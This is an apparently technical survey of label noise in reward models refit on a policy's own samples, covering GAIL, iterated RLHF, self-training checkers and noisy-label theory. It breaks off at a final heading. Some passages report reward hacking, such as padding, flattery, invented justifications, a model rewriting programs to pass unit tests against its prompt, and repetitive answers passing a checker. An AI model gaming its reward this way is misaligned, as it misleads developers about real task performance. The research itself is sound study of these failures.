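# Shifting label noise in reward models trained on a policy's own samples

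## Reward models that learn from the policy they train

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of another machine-learning model, called the policy, which trains on those scores. In a given situation, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. For a simulated robot, an action might be a set of forces on the joints. For a language model, it is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers use reward models when they cannot write the goal as a formula, such as when they want a language model to give helpful explanations.

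A large family of methods takes much of the reward model's training data from the policy itself. The simplest version collects the policy's latest outputs and some reference outputs, such as recordings of an expert. It trains the reward model to score the reference outputs high and the policy's outputs low, updates the policy towards higher scores, and repeats. A low score is correct for nearly all of the policy's outputs early in training, but it may not be later, because the goal is a policy whose outputs match the reference.

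### Labels, losses and optimisers

A reward model learns from positive examples, labeled "good", and negative examples, labeled "bad". If it works as a classifier, its output D(x) is the estimated probability that x is a positive. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log D(x) for a positive and −log(1 − D(x)) for a negative. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is positive and about 2.3 if it is negative. The loss depends on the label and the output but not on the sample's actual quality, so training lowers the score of a good sample with a negative label just as it would for a bad one.

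Many language-model pipelines use comparisons instead. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one, y_w, over the worse one, y_l. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming a judge who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. At a score difference of 1, the judge picks the better response about 73% of the time. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, provided they are random and become rarer as the score difference grows. If most annotators make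 the same mistake, the reward model learns scores that reflect it.

An optimiser then updates the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes better-than-expected actions more likely and clips its objective so that a large change in one step brings no extra gain. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward, and instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same question. Most pipelines add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning.

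### Adversarial imitation

In imitation learning the learner has recordings of an expert, no reward signal and no way to ask the expert for more. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method for this setting, now known as GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that separates its images from real ones. In GAIL the classifier, or discriminator, is the reward model. Each round has three steps:

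1. Run the current policy and record the pairs of states and actions (s, a) that it visits.
2. Update the discriminator by a gradient step, with the expert's pairs as positives and the fresh pairs as negatives.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning towards pairs that the discriminator rates as expert-like.

The two models pull a single objective in opposite directions:

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

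Here π is the policy, E is an average over the expert's or the policy's pairs, and H(π) is an entropy term that rewards varied behaviour. Ho and Ermon switched off the entropy term in all but one of their nine control tasks. D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, and a common choice of reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)). *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and most recent work use this convention. Ho and Ermon's paper reverses it, with D near 1 for the policy and log D as a cost, which often causes confusion. On the harder tasks, which included a walking humanoid, their policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

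*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) gives the standard result that a perfect discriminator's output, before it is squashed into a probability D, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency of visiting a state-action pair to the policy's. If both visit a pair equally often, D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.69. If the policy visits it twice as often as the expert, D falls to 1/3 and the reward to about 0.41, even if the action is correct.

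The algorithm labels each sample in this loop by its origin, as positive if it came from the expert's demonstrations and negative if it came from the policy. Nobody checks whether the action was any good, so a label can be wrong about quality. A successful action by the policy counts as a negative (a false negative), and a fumbled demonstration counts as a positive (a false positive). The contamination rate is the share of the policy's samples that match the expert's in quality but are labeled negative. It is close to zero for an untrained policy.

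The same scheme works for text. Zeng and colleagues describe a loop that trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred and the policy's response is always rejected. They call this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. However, high-quality demonstrations justify only the preferred labels, because a policy response that equals the demonstration is still labeled as rejected.

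### Iterated RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the policy against that reward model. In the iterated form, they collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, refit the reward model and repeat.

An early large example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the last phase, the team updated the deployed models roughly once a week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons to the about 96,000 collected earlier for helpfulness.

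Here the annotator labels the quality of one response relative to another. Both responses usually come from the policy or a closely related model, so one of the policy's own outputs wins every comparison, and "negative" means only "worse than the other". A wrong label is a preference for the worse response. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement reflects the researchers' own mistakes, but the labels were fairly noisy from the start. An improving policy does not automatically turn these labels into false negatives, as it does in GAIL, but it can make the choice harder because both responses may now be good.

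### Self-training

In self-training, the labels for individual outputs come from the model itself, from the outcomes of its attempts (rollouts), or from an automatic checker, rather than from a person. Such a checker might be a program that compares a final answer with the known solution.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updates a learned reward model on the policy's latest responses, each labelled correct or incorrect by outcome. On easy prompts nearly all the labels are "correct", so the method gives the rarer outcome more weight. If the estimated success rate on a prompt is 90%, each response labelled correct gets weight 0.1 and each one labelled incorrect gets 0.9. This keeps the reward model from learning to predict "correct" every time, but it also amplifies the checker's false negatives. At that success rate, a right answer that the checker rejects weighs nine times as much as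 one it accepts.

Checkers do make such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues describe the scoring rule from one replication of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The rule gives 2 points for an answer that matches the solution, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 for an answer that is missing or that the checker cannot parse. A correct answer that the checker cannot parse therefore scores lower than a wrong answer that it can.

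False positives are a greater concern than false negatives when rewards come from a majority vote over the model's own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a rule that gives reward 1 to the most common answer among several samples and 0 to the rest. Under this rule, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong and every reward for it is a false positive.

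### Why refit on the policy's samples

A developer could avoid much of this by training the reward model once and freezing it, but a frozen reward model is reliable, at best, on outputs that resemble its training data, and the policy moves away from those data as it trains. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* shows that reward models with similar test scores on ordinary data can give very different rewards to the outputs of the policy trained against them. Even the random seed used in pretraining made a large difference to the resulting policies.

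The failure can happen quickly. In one run in *Stop Summation* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter language model was trained on maths problems using a checker for the final answer and a reward model for the individual steps. Around step 360, the policy produced long, highly repetitive responses that the checker marked correct. The reward model could in principle have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it. Reward and accuracy both fell sharply within five gradient steps.

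Refitting is meant to keep the reward model's training data close to the samples it scores, and schedules vary widely. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares offline, periodic and online updating, the last of which uses the latest reward parameters at each policy update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a light refit after each policy step, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) refits the reward model in each iteration before using its scores. The iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* mixes 10% of old data into each new training set.

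When a reward model is refitted on a policy's own samples, the policy determines what the reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A standard policy update treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how current outputs will change later scores. The paper shows that the policy can then settle on low-quality outputs that the reward model overrates, and that refitting on those outputs can reinforce the error, a failure it calls alignment collapse. This can happen even when the labels are correct. In the paper's simulations, the reward model trained on the true utility of each output, and collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent that utility.

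### Reward collapse, reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward collapse means that the learned reward no longer separates good samples from bad ones. In the extreme case in GAIL, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, so every action earns the same reward of 0.69 and the policy has nothing to learn from. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the discriminator's task as growing harder as the policy improves, and if the policy has matched the expert, 1/2 everywhere is the correct output. It is a failure only if the policy still produces bad samples, so an experimenter needs some measure of true performance to distinguish the two cases.

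The phrase has other meanings in the literature, which differ from the loss of discrimination discussed here. Song and others used it in 2023 for an effect of ranking losses, in which a reward model produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt, whether the prompt is open-ended or has one right answer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses it for training runs in which a model's reasoning becomes very short and its accuracy drops.

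Reward hacking is nearly the reverse problem. The reward model still separates samples clearly, but it does so using the wrong features, and the policy raises the learned reward without getting better at the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list padding, flattery and invented justifications among the common forms. They say strong optimisation leads the policy to produce samples that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality.

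Overoptimisation is the stage at which further training on the learned reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They used its verdicts on pairs of responses to train smaller proxy models, froze the proxies and optimised against them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

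R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and past that point more optimisation does harm. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

The terms "overoptimisation" and "reward hacking" are also used loosely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing, and Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition of hacking that already requires the true reward to fall. Distinguishing them is more useful. A policy that pads its answers without changing their quality is hacking the reward, and if the padding makes the answers worse, it is also overoptimising.

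Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on noise-free labels, with the response that had the higher gold score always winning the comparison. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without wrong labels, so finding it in a training run is not evidence that wrong labels caused it. When the reward model is repeatedly refitted on the policy's own samples, the labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy's improvement changes how many of the next labels are wrong. It remains an open question whether this changing error rate flattens the learned reward, makes it easier to exploit, or does little harm beyond what would occur with a frozen reward model trained on perfect labels.

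## When a negative label is wrong, and how the share of wrong labels grows

To follow the error rate of the labels through training, one needs a quantity that tracks the policy's progress. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, treat the policy's data as a blend of two sources, an expert and a non-expert who earns less true reward on average:

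policy data = κ × expert data + (1 − κ) × non-expert data

"Data" here means a density over state-action pairs, or how often each pair comes up when the policy runs. The mixing weight κ is the contamination rate, which rises from near 0 for an untrained policy to 1 for a policy that matches the expert. If a training batch holds equal numbers of expert and policy samples, and every demonstration is good, then a fraction κ/2 of the labels are wrong, all of them negative.

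Tangkaratt and colleagues also treat the demonstrations as a mixture, with a share α from the expert and the rest from the non-expert, and they assume that α lies between 0.5 and 1. The share of wrong positive labels stays at 1 − α over time because the demonstrations don't change, while the share of wrong negative labels rises with κ.

Nobody observes κ directly. This mixture weight changes as the optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters, in a way that Tangkaratt and colleagues can neither set nor evaluate. The training data may also lag behind the policy. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2020) draw their policy samples from a replay buffer of past experience, and note that the share of good samples in it should rise as the policy improves. If κ climbed steadily from 0 to 0.9 and the buffer kept everything, about 45% of the stored negatives would be mislabelled at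 the end, compared with 90% of fresh ones.

### Where the mixture is unrealistic

The equation assumes that the policy's good samples look like the expert's. *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equation for image generators. It explicitly substitutes the distribution of real images for the unknown distribution of good generated images, on the grounds that the two kinds of image are similar.

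However, a policy's samples can be as good as the expert's without resembling them. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to repair buggy programs, with unit tests as the only reward. The model learned to pass more tests by rewriting programs from scratch, despite being prompted not to, whereas the human fixes in the dataset changed little of the original code. During this run, κ rose if judged by the tests but hardly moved if judged by the equation, because few of the model's patches could pass for draws from the human distribution. Below, κ still means the share of policy samples that are as good as the expert's, and the mixture model adds the assumption that those samples are also distributed like the expert's.

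The mixture also describes gradual improvement poorly. Taken literally, it implies that a policy with κ = 0.5 performs like the expert half the time and like a beginner the other half. A half-trained walking robot is more likely to walk poorly all the time. Its failures also change during training, from flailing to near misses, whereas the equation has one fixed non-expert. Tangkaratt and colleagues did not follow this assumption strictly in their own experiments, since they collected non-expert demonstrations from five snapshots of a policy at different stages of training, which covers a range of skill. The mixture works reasonably well for tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as lifting an object. For the quality of a gait, κ depends on how good a gait must be to count as expert.

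When wrong labels first appear also depends on whether each label covers a single step or a whole episode. GAIL labels single state-action pairs, and some are mislabelled from the first round, because an episode that goes wrong at the last step may contain hundreds of steps that the expert would also have taken. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) labels whole episodes instead, so no label is wrong until the policy first succeeds.

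### Read as a record of origin, the label is never wrong

The discussion above assumes that a negative label means "bad". *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), whose method GAIL borrowed from, instead defines the label as the sample's source, with 1 for the training data and 0 for the generator. Under that definition, the label 0 is correct even for a generated sample that is indistinguishable from real data.

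The density-ratio result for a perfect discriminator follows from this definition. Suppose that the reference data produce a sample x with density p and the policy produces it with density q. The discriminator's output D at x should maximise

p log D + q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives D = p/(p + q). This output depends on x only through the ratio p/q, so the quality of x has no separate effect. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this D into the training objective and obtained −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. A generator that minimises the objective therefore matches the data distribution.

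Ho and Ermon extended the result to state-action pairs, so at GAIL's intended equilibrium the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the reward is flat. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, therefore treats GAIL as a way to imitate an expert, not to recover the reward the expert was pursuing. The final discriminator is useless, but this does not matter to a developer who wants only the policy and will discard it.

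The best evidence for this reading is that a method can work well when nearly every negative is a success. Damani and colleagues multiply the result of an automatic check by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output. An output that fails the check earns zero regardless of the discriminator's score, so, as they point out, the discriminator needs only correct outputs as negatives. If labels are judged by quality, κ would then be 1 from the first step. In bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits close in size to human ones. In story writing, where an LLM judge replaced the unit tests, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Negative labels on correct patches helped because they steered the policy away from working patches that a programmer would not recognise.

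Labels that record whether a sample came from a person or the model can also carry information that no verdict on a single sample contains. When Damani and colleagues trained only on the judge's preferences, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, against about 10% of the human ones. An ominous story isn't faulty in itself, so a grader who marked each story on its merits would miss the excess, but the density ratio reflects it. If tone were the only visible feature and half of the model's stories were ominous, the best discriminator would give an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

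The drawback is that the discriminator can use any difference between the two sources to tell them apart. When it was given the raw text of the stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the team gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. In both versions, every label correctly identified which source the story came from.

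### Read as a verdict on quality, every success is mislabelled

The opposite case is strongest where the task has a definite goal and style doesn't matter. Żołna and colleagues work in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key" and either succeeds or fails. They observe that GAIL assumes the discriminator will reward the desired behaviour, but trains it only to reward the expert. Early in training this makes no difference, because only the expert succeeds. Once the agent succeeds too, success no longer identifies the expert, and the discriminator can lower its loss only by learning features of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task. If the agent becomes perfect, rewards for successful episodes could fall as low as those for failures.

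Defenders of the origin reading can cite the equilibrium proof, since a perfect agent does not need an informative reward. Guo and colleagues object that such proofs concern the end of training. Midway through, a generator produces both good and bad samples, and the standard labels treat them alike. Guo and colleagues also suggest that some generated images may be more realistic than some real ones, which makes "fake" an odd thing to teach. The objection is fair, because the convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and no real run meets either condition. But the objection does not show that the rewards during training are harmful, because the density ratio is well defined throughout training and may still rank good samples above bad ones.

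The two approaches treat the policy's successful samples in opposite ways. In a diagnostic test, Żołna and colleagues used the true reward to remove successes from the negatives, and the agent then needed at most a tenth as much experience. Damani and colleagues discard the failures and keep the successes as negatives. Both report gains, and the results are compatible because the discriminators served different purposes. In BabyAI, the discriminator was the policy's only source of information about success, whereas in bug fixing, unit tests supplied that information and the discriminator added a signal about style. When Damani and colleagues removed the tests and trained on the discriminator's score alone, accuracy did not improve.

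Whether a negative label on a success counts as noise therefore depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. A practical test is to ask whether the developer would want the policy to produce fewer samples like this one. The developer would want fewer correct patches that needlessly replace a whole program, so a negative label on such a patch is informative. If an agent reaches the yellow key by a slightly unusual route, the developer would have no such objection, and a negative label would be a false negative. Describing mislabeled successes as contamination assumes a task of this second kind.

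### A worked example with two outcomes

Even in such a task, a rising κ need not ruin the reward. Suppose that every episode ends in either success or failure, that the discriminator sees only the outcome, and that it has unlimited data and reaches its optimum. All the demonstrations succeed. The policy succeeds with probability κ. The formula D = p/(p + q) then gives

D(success) = 1/(1 + κ) and D(failure) = 0/(0 + 1 − κ) = 0

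With the usual GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), a success gets log(1 + 1/κ) and a failure gets 0. The reward for a success is 3.04 at κ = 0.05, 1.10 at κ = 0.5, and 0.72 at κ = 0.95. The gap between success and failure shrinks by about three quarters over this range, but it never drops below log 2, or 0.69.

The shrinkage may not do much damage. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a smaller gap matters only relative to something that doesn't shrink with it. Candidates include a KL penalty with a fixed weight, the entropy term in the GAIL objective, and random error in the discriminator's scores. Relative to the gap, each of these is about four times as large at κ = 0.95 as at κ = 0.05.

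How much the gap shrinks also depends on the reward formula. The one in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is log D − log(1 − D), which for an optimal discriminator equals the logarithm of the density ratio. A success then earns −log κ, which falls from 3.00 to 0.05 over the same range, while a failure earns minus infinity, or a large negative number if the implementation keeps D away from zero. With a floor of D = 0.01, the gap falls from about 7.6 to 4.6, a loss of less than two fifths. Damani and colleagues use D itself as the discriminator's part of the reward, which falls from 0.95 to 0.51 for a success. The GAIL formula loses a larger share of the gap because its reward, as Chirra and colleagues describe it, is close to zero for samples that the discriminator attributes to the policy and grows roughly linearly for those it attributes to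 the expert. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the reward for successes, which contamination lowers.

Now let one demonstration in five be a failure, so that α = 0.8. The formula becomes

D(success) = α/(α + κ) and D(failure) = (1 − α)/((1 − α) + (1 − κ))

At κ = 0.9, a success gets 0.8/1.7, or 0.47, and a failure gets 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The discriminator now prefers failures. The resulting GAIL rewards are:

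| κ | Success, all demonstrations good | Failure, all demonstrations good | Success, 80% good | Failure, 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.61 |

The reward starts to favour failures over successes when κ passes α, a threshold that also follows from a general theorem on noisy labels. This is correct if the labels are read as marking a sample's origin. The policy now fails less often than the demonstrators did, so a failure is evidence that a sample came from the reference data, and a faithful copy ought to fail more. A policy trained on this reward alone should settle at 80% success, because the reward pushes κ up when it is below 0.8 and down when it is above. Tangkaratt and colleagues make the corresponding point about density-matching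 methods in general, which learn a mixture of the expert and the non-expert when the demonstrations are impure. In practice, then, impure positives put a ceiling on the policy. The reward reverses only if something else has taken the policy above that ceiling, for instance because it began training more capable than some of the demonstrators, or because a second reward pushes it upwards.

### What contamination needs in order to do real damage

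With unlimited data and pure demonstrations, then, contamination alone weakens the reward but does not change how it ranks outcomes. This result depends partly on the example's discriminator seeing only the outcome, whereas real discriminators see much more. Suppose that every demonstration has an irrelevant feature, such as a particular lighting in the camera image, that the policy's episodes never have. The best discriminator then gives D = 0 to every policy episode, so the reward collapses to zero for successes and failures alike.

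Strictly, this is true at every value of κ, including κ = 0.05, so the damage comes from the mark rather than from contamination. Contamination changes how much a discriminator gains by using the mark. Suppose there are equal numbers of expert and policy episodes, and a classifier labels every success "expert" and every failure "policy". It is right on a share 1 − κ/2 of the episodes. At κ = 0.05 that is 97.5%, and learning the mark would add 2.5 percentage points. At κ = 0.95 it is 52.5%, barely better than guessing, and the mark would add 47.5 points. Early in training, when κ is low, a discriminator that already uses the outcome gains little by also learning the mark, so it will probably score an unmarked success quite high. Later, when κ is high, the training loss strongly favours using the mark.

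Small datasets produce many wrong negative labels, even when the expert and the policy do not differ systematically. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited. Ho and Ermon note that exact matching would keep the policy from ever visiting those pairs, simply for lack of data. The formula p/(p + q) describes an ideal discriminator that knows both densities. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes it from the "empirical discriminator" that developers train on a finite sample. A flexible enough network can memorise that sample, giving 1 to each recorded demonstration and 0 to each recorded policy episode, good or bad. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues warned that optimising the discriminator fully on a finite dataset would overfit, and they alternated short updates of the discriminator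 and the generator instead.

Held-out demonstrations can reveal memorisation, because a discriminator that has learned what success looks like should accept expert episodes it was not trained on. Xu and Denil ran this check on a simulated robot arm learning to lift an object. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but rejected more and more of the held-out ones as training progressed.

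## What noisy-label theory predicts as the noise rate moves

In the two-outcome example, the discriminator's only input was success or failure. The theory of learning from noisy labels covers discriminators with any input features, but each theorem assumes a particular pattern of label errors. The harm from a rising contamination rate depends partly on which pattern the policy's mislabelled successes follow.

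### Four models of label noise

The simplest model, symmetric noise, flips every label with the same probability. If that probability is 20%, good and bad samples each keep their correct label four times in five, so a flexible classifier with plenty of data can still learn the right answer. Long and Servedio (2010) proved that with a more restricted classifier, such as a linear one, minimising a standard convex loss under symmetric noise can do no better than random guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) avoids this failure by using a convex loss that has no lower bound.

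Class-conditional noise allows one flip rate for good samples and another for bad ones. This is closer to adversarial imitation, where no bad sample has a positive label if the demonstrations are pure. In a batch with equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, a good sample has a negative label with probability κ/(α + κ), which is 47% at α = 1 and κ = 0.9.

In 2013, Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed a model called mutually contaminated distributions. It describes two pools of samples, each a mixture of the same two sources, rather than individual label flips. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume mixtures that fit this model, with good samples making up a share α of the demonstrations and a share κ of the policy's samples.

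*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013), a longer version of the 2013 proposal, applies the model to a detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Fission emits both, so nobody can collect a pure neutron sample, and around half of the "neutron" pool may be gamma rays. Bayes' rule converts between the mix in each pool and the flip rates, which also depend on the size of each pool. With ten policy samples for every demonstration, the 47% above becomes 90%, even though α and κ are the same.

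Instance-dependent noise is the most general of the four models. It lets the flip probability vary from one sample to the next.

### When a policy's samples fit the pools

The pools share one "good" distribution, so the model fits adversarial imitation only if the policy's successes look like the expert's. To see what happens otherwise, let e(x) be the density of the expert's samples and s(x) the density of the policy's successes. With pure demonstrations and pools of equal size, a good sample x carries a negative label with probability

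κs(x) / (κs(x) + e(x))

If s and e are identical, they cancel, and the noise rate is κ/(1 + κ) for every good sample. If they differ, the noise rate depends on x. At κ = 0.5, a kind of success that the policy produces ten times as often as the expert gets a negative label 83% of the time, while a kind that the expert produces ten times as often as the policy gets one less than 5% of the time. A success that the expert never produces always gets a negative label, as happened with the bug-fixing model that rewrote whole programs.

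Guarantees are much weaker for this kind of noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that ordinary classification still works if, at each x, the labels of good and bad samples flip at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Adversarial imitation with pure demonstrations does not meet this condition, because only the labels of good samples flip.

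The condition does not make the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on good and bad samples, robust to label noise. Suppose 20% of the samples are good. The classifier with the lowest balanced error then accepts a sample if its probability of being good under clean labels exceeds 20%. On the noisy labels, the matching threshold is still 20% for a sample whose label never flips, but 38% for one whose label flips 30% of the time, so no single threshold works for both.

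Menon and colleagues also found that label noise preserves the ranking of samples if, roughly, errors are most common where the true label is most ambiguous. Human annotators fit this condition because they make mistakes on hard cases, but it fails when a policy succeeds in an unusual style, since the success may be obvious and still nearly always be mislabeled. The results below therefore apply best to tasks where successes look alike.

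### The contaminated-risk identity

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, worked out what a classifier learns from two contaminated pools. Let g(x) be the discriminator's raw score, before the function σ squashes it into the probability D. A positive score means "good" and a negative score means "bad". The loss is ℓ(g) for a sample with a positive label and ℓ(−g) for one with a negative label. A loss is symmetric if

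ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every z, where K is a constant

The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), are both symmetric with K = 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is not symmetric. GAIL uses it in the form of binary cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss written in terms of D.

Let A be the average loss on correctly labeled good samples, and B the average loss on correctly labeled bad samples. The clean balanced risk is R = (A + B)/2. In practice the discriminator trains on demonstrations and policy samples, and its risk on those can be worked out in three steps.

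1. A share α of the demonstrations are good and cost A on average. The rest are bad samples with a positive label. Each costs ℓ(g), which by symmetry equals K − ℓ(−g), so they cost K − B on average. The average over all demonstrations is αA + (1 − α)(K − B).
2. A share κ of the policy's samples are good samples with a negative label, which cost K − A on average by the same argument. The rest cost B. The average over all policy samples is κ(K − A) + (1 − κ)B.
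3. Add the two averages and halve the sum. The coefficient of A is α − κ. The coefficient of B is −(1 − α) + (1 − κ), which is also α − κ.

The result is

contaminated risk = (α − κ) × R + K(1 − α + κ)/2

Only R depends on the discriminator. Contamination rescales the clean risk and adds a constant, so it doesn't change which discriminator is best as long as α − κ is positive.

Parts of this were already known. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, credit Menon and others with proving in 2015 that clean and contaminated labels have the same best classifier under the zero-one loss, for both the balanced error and the AUC (the probability that a random good sample scores higher than a random bad one). Van Rooyen and others then extended the balanced-error result to every symmetric loss. The 2019 paper added the exact relation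 for any loss and showed that the identity above also holds for the AUC. The AUC is arguably the more relevant measure for a reward model, because policy optimisation requires good samples to outscore bad ones and doesn't use a threshold.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, the 2015 work showed that balanced error is the only combination of the two error rates whose best classifier stays the same for all noise levels and class proportions. The ordinary error rate depends on how common good samples are, so contamination generally moves its best threshold.

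### What changes under the logistic loss

If the loss is not symmetric, K − A and K − B are no longer valid substitutions, and the constant becomes a term that depends on the discriminator:

½ × [κ × average of γ over good samples + (1 − α) × average of γ over bad samples]

where γ(x) = ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g). For the logistic loss, γ is smallest at a score of zero, where it is 1.39, and it grows roughly in line with the size of the score, reaching 5.01 at g = 5. With pure demonstrations only the first part remains. It amounts to a charge for confident scores on good samples, and the charge rises with κ. The best score for a sample that is certainly good is then −log κ, which falls from 3.0 at κ = 0.05 to 0.11 at κ = 0.9.

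That score never becomes negative, so a discriminator that can choose each sample's score freely still puts good samples on the correct side of zero. A restricted discriminator is at risk because reducing the loss on some samples can make it rank others incorrectly.

How much this hurts performance in practice varies. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues, 2019) used keywords to split documents into two impure pools and trained the same neural network on them with each loss. The sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss on all five datasets, by 4 points of AUC on one, 1.7 on another, and half a point or less on the other three.

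A symmetric loss adds no penalty for confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that its ideal classifier depends only on which label is more likely for each sample, so the ideal score for a good sample stays at its upper limit until κ reaches α. The shrinking gap between success and failure in the two-outcome example therefore comes from the cross-entropy loss and is not an inevitable result of contamination. However, the score under a symmetric loss no longer measures how likely a sample is to be good, so a merely promising attempt and a flawless one can receive the same reward.

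### While κ stays below α

The contamination rate κ appears only in the identity's scaling factor and constant, so the best discriminator stays the same even if κ doubles from one round to the next. This holds without an estimate of κ.

This result requires the good and bad sources to stay fixed. If the policy's typical failures change, the best discriminator changes too, as it would even with perfect labels.

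Rankings survive as well. Call a sample's true ratio the number of times more common it is among good samples than among bad ones, and its observed ratio the number of times more common it is among demonstrations than among the policy's samples. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, while κ is below α, a sample with a higher true ratio always has a higher observed ratio. With pure demonstrations their formula reduces to

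observed ratio = r / (1 − κ + κr), where r is the true ratio

| True ratio | Observed, κ = 0.5 | Observed, κ = 0.9 | Observed, κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The order of the samples never changes, but the observed ratios at the top of the scale move much closer together. At κ = 0.9, a sample that is a hundred times more typical of good behaviour than of bad has an observed ratio of 1.11, against 1.05 for one that is only twice as typical. Clear failures still stand out, with an observed ratio of 0.09. A discriminator with limited data should therefore lose the ability to make fine distinctions among decent samples well before it stops detecting obvious failures.

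### When κ passes α

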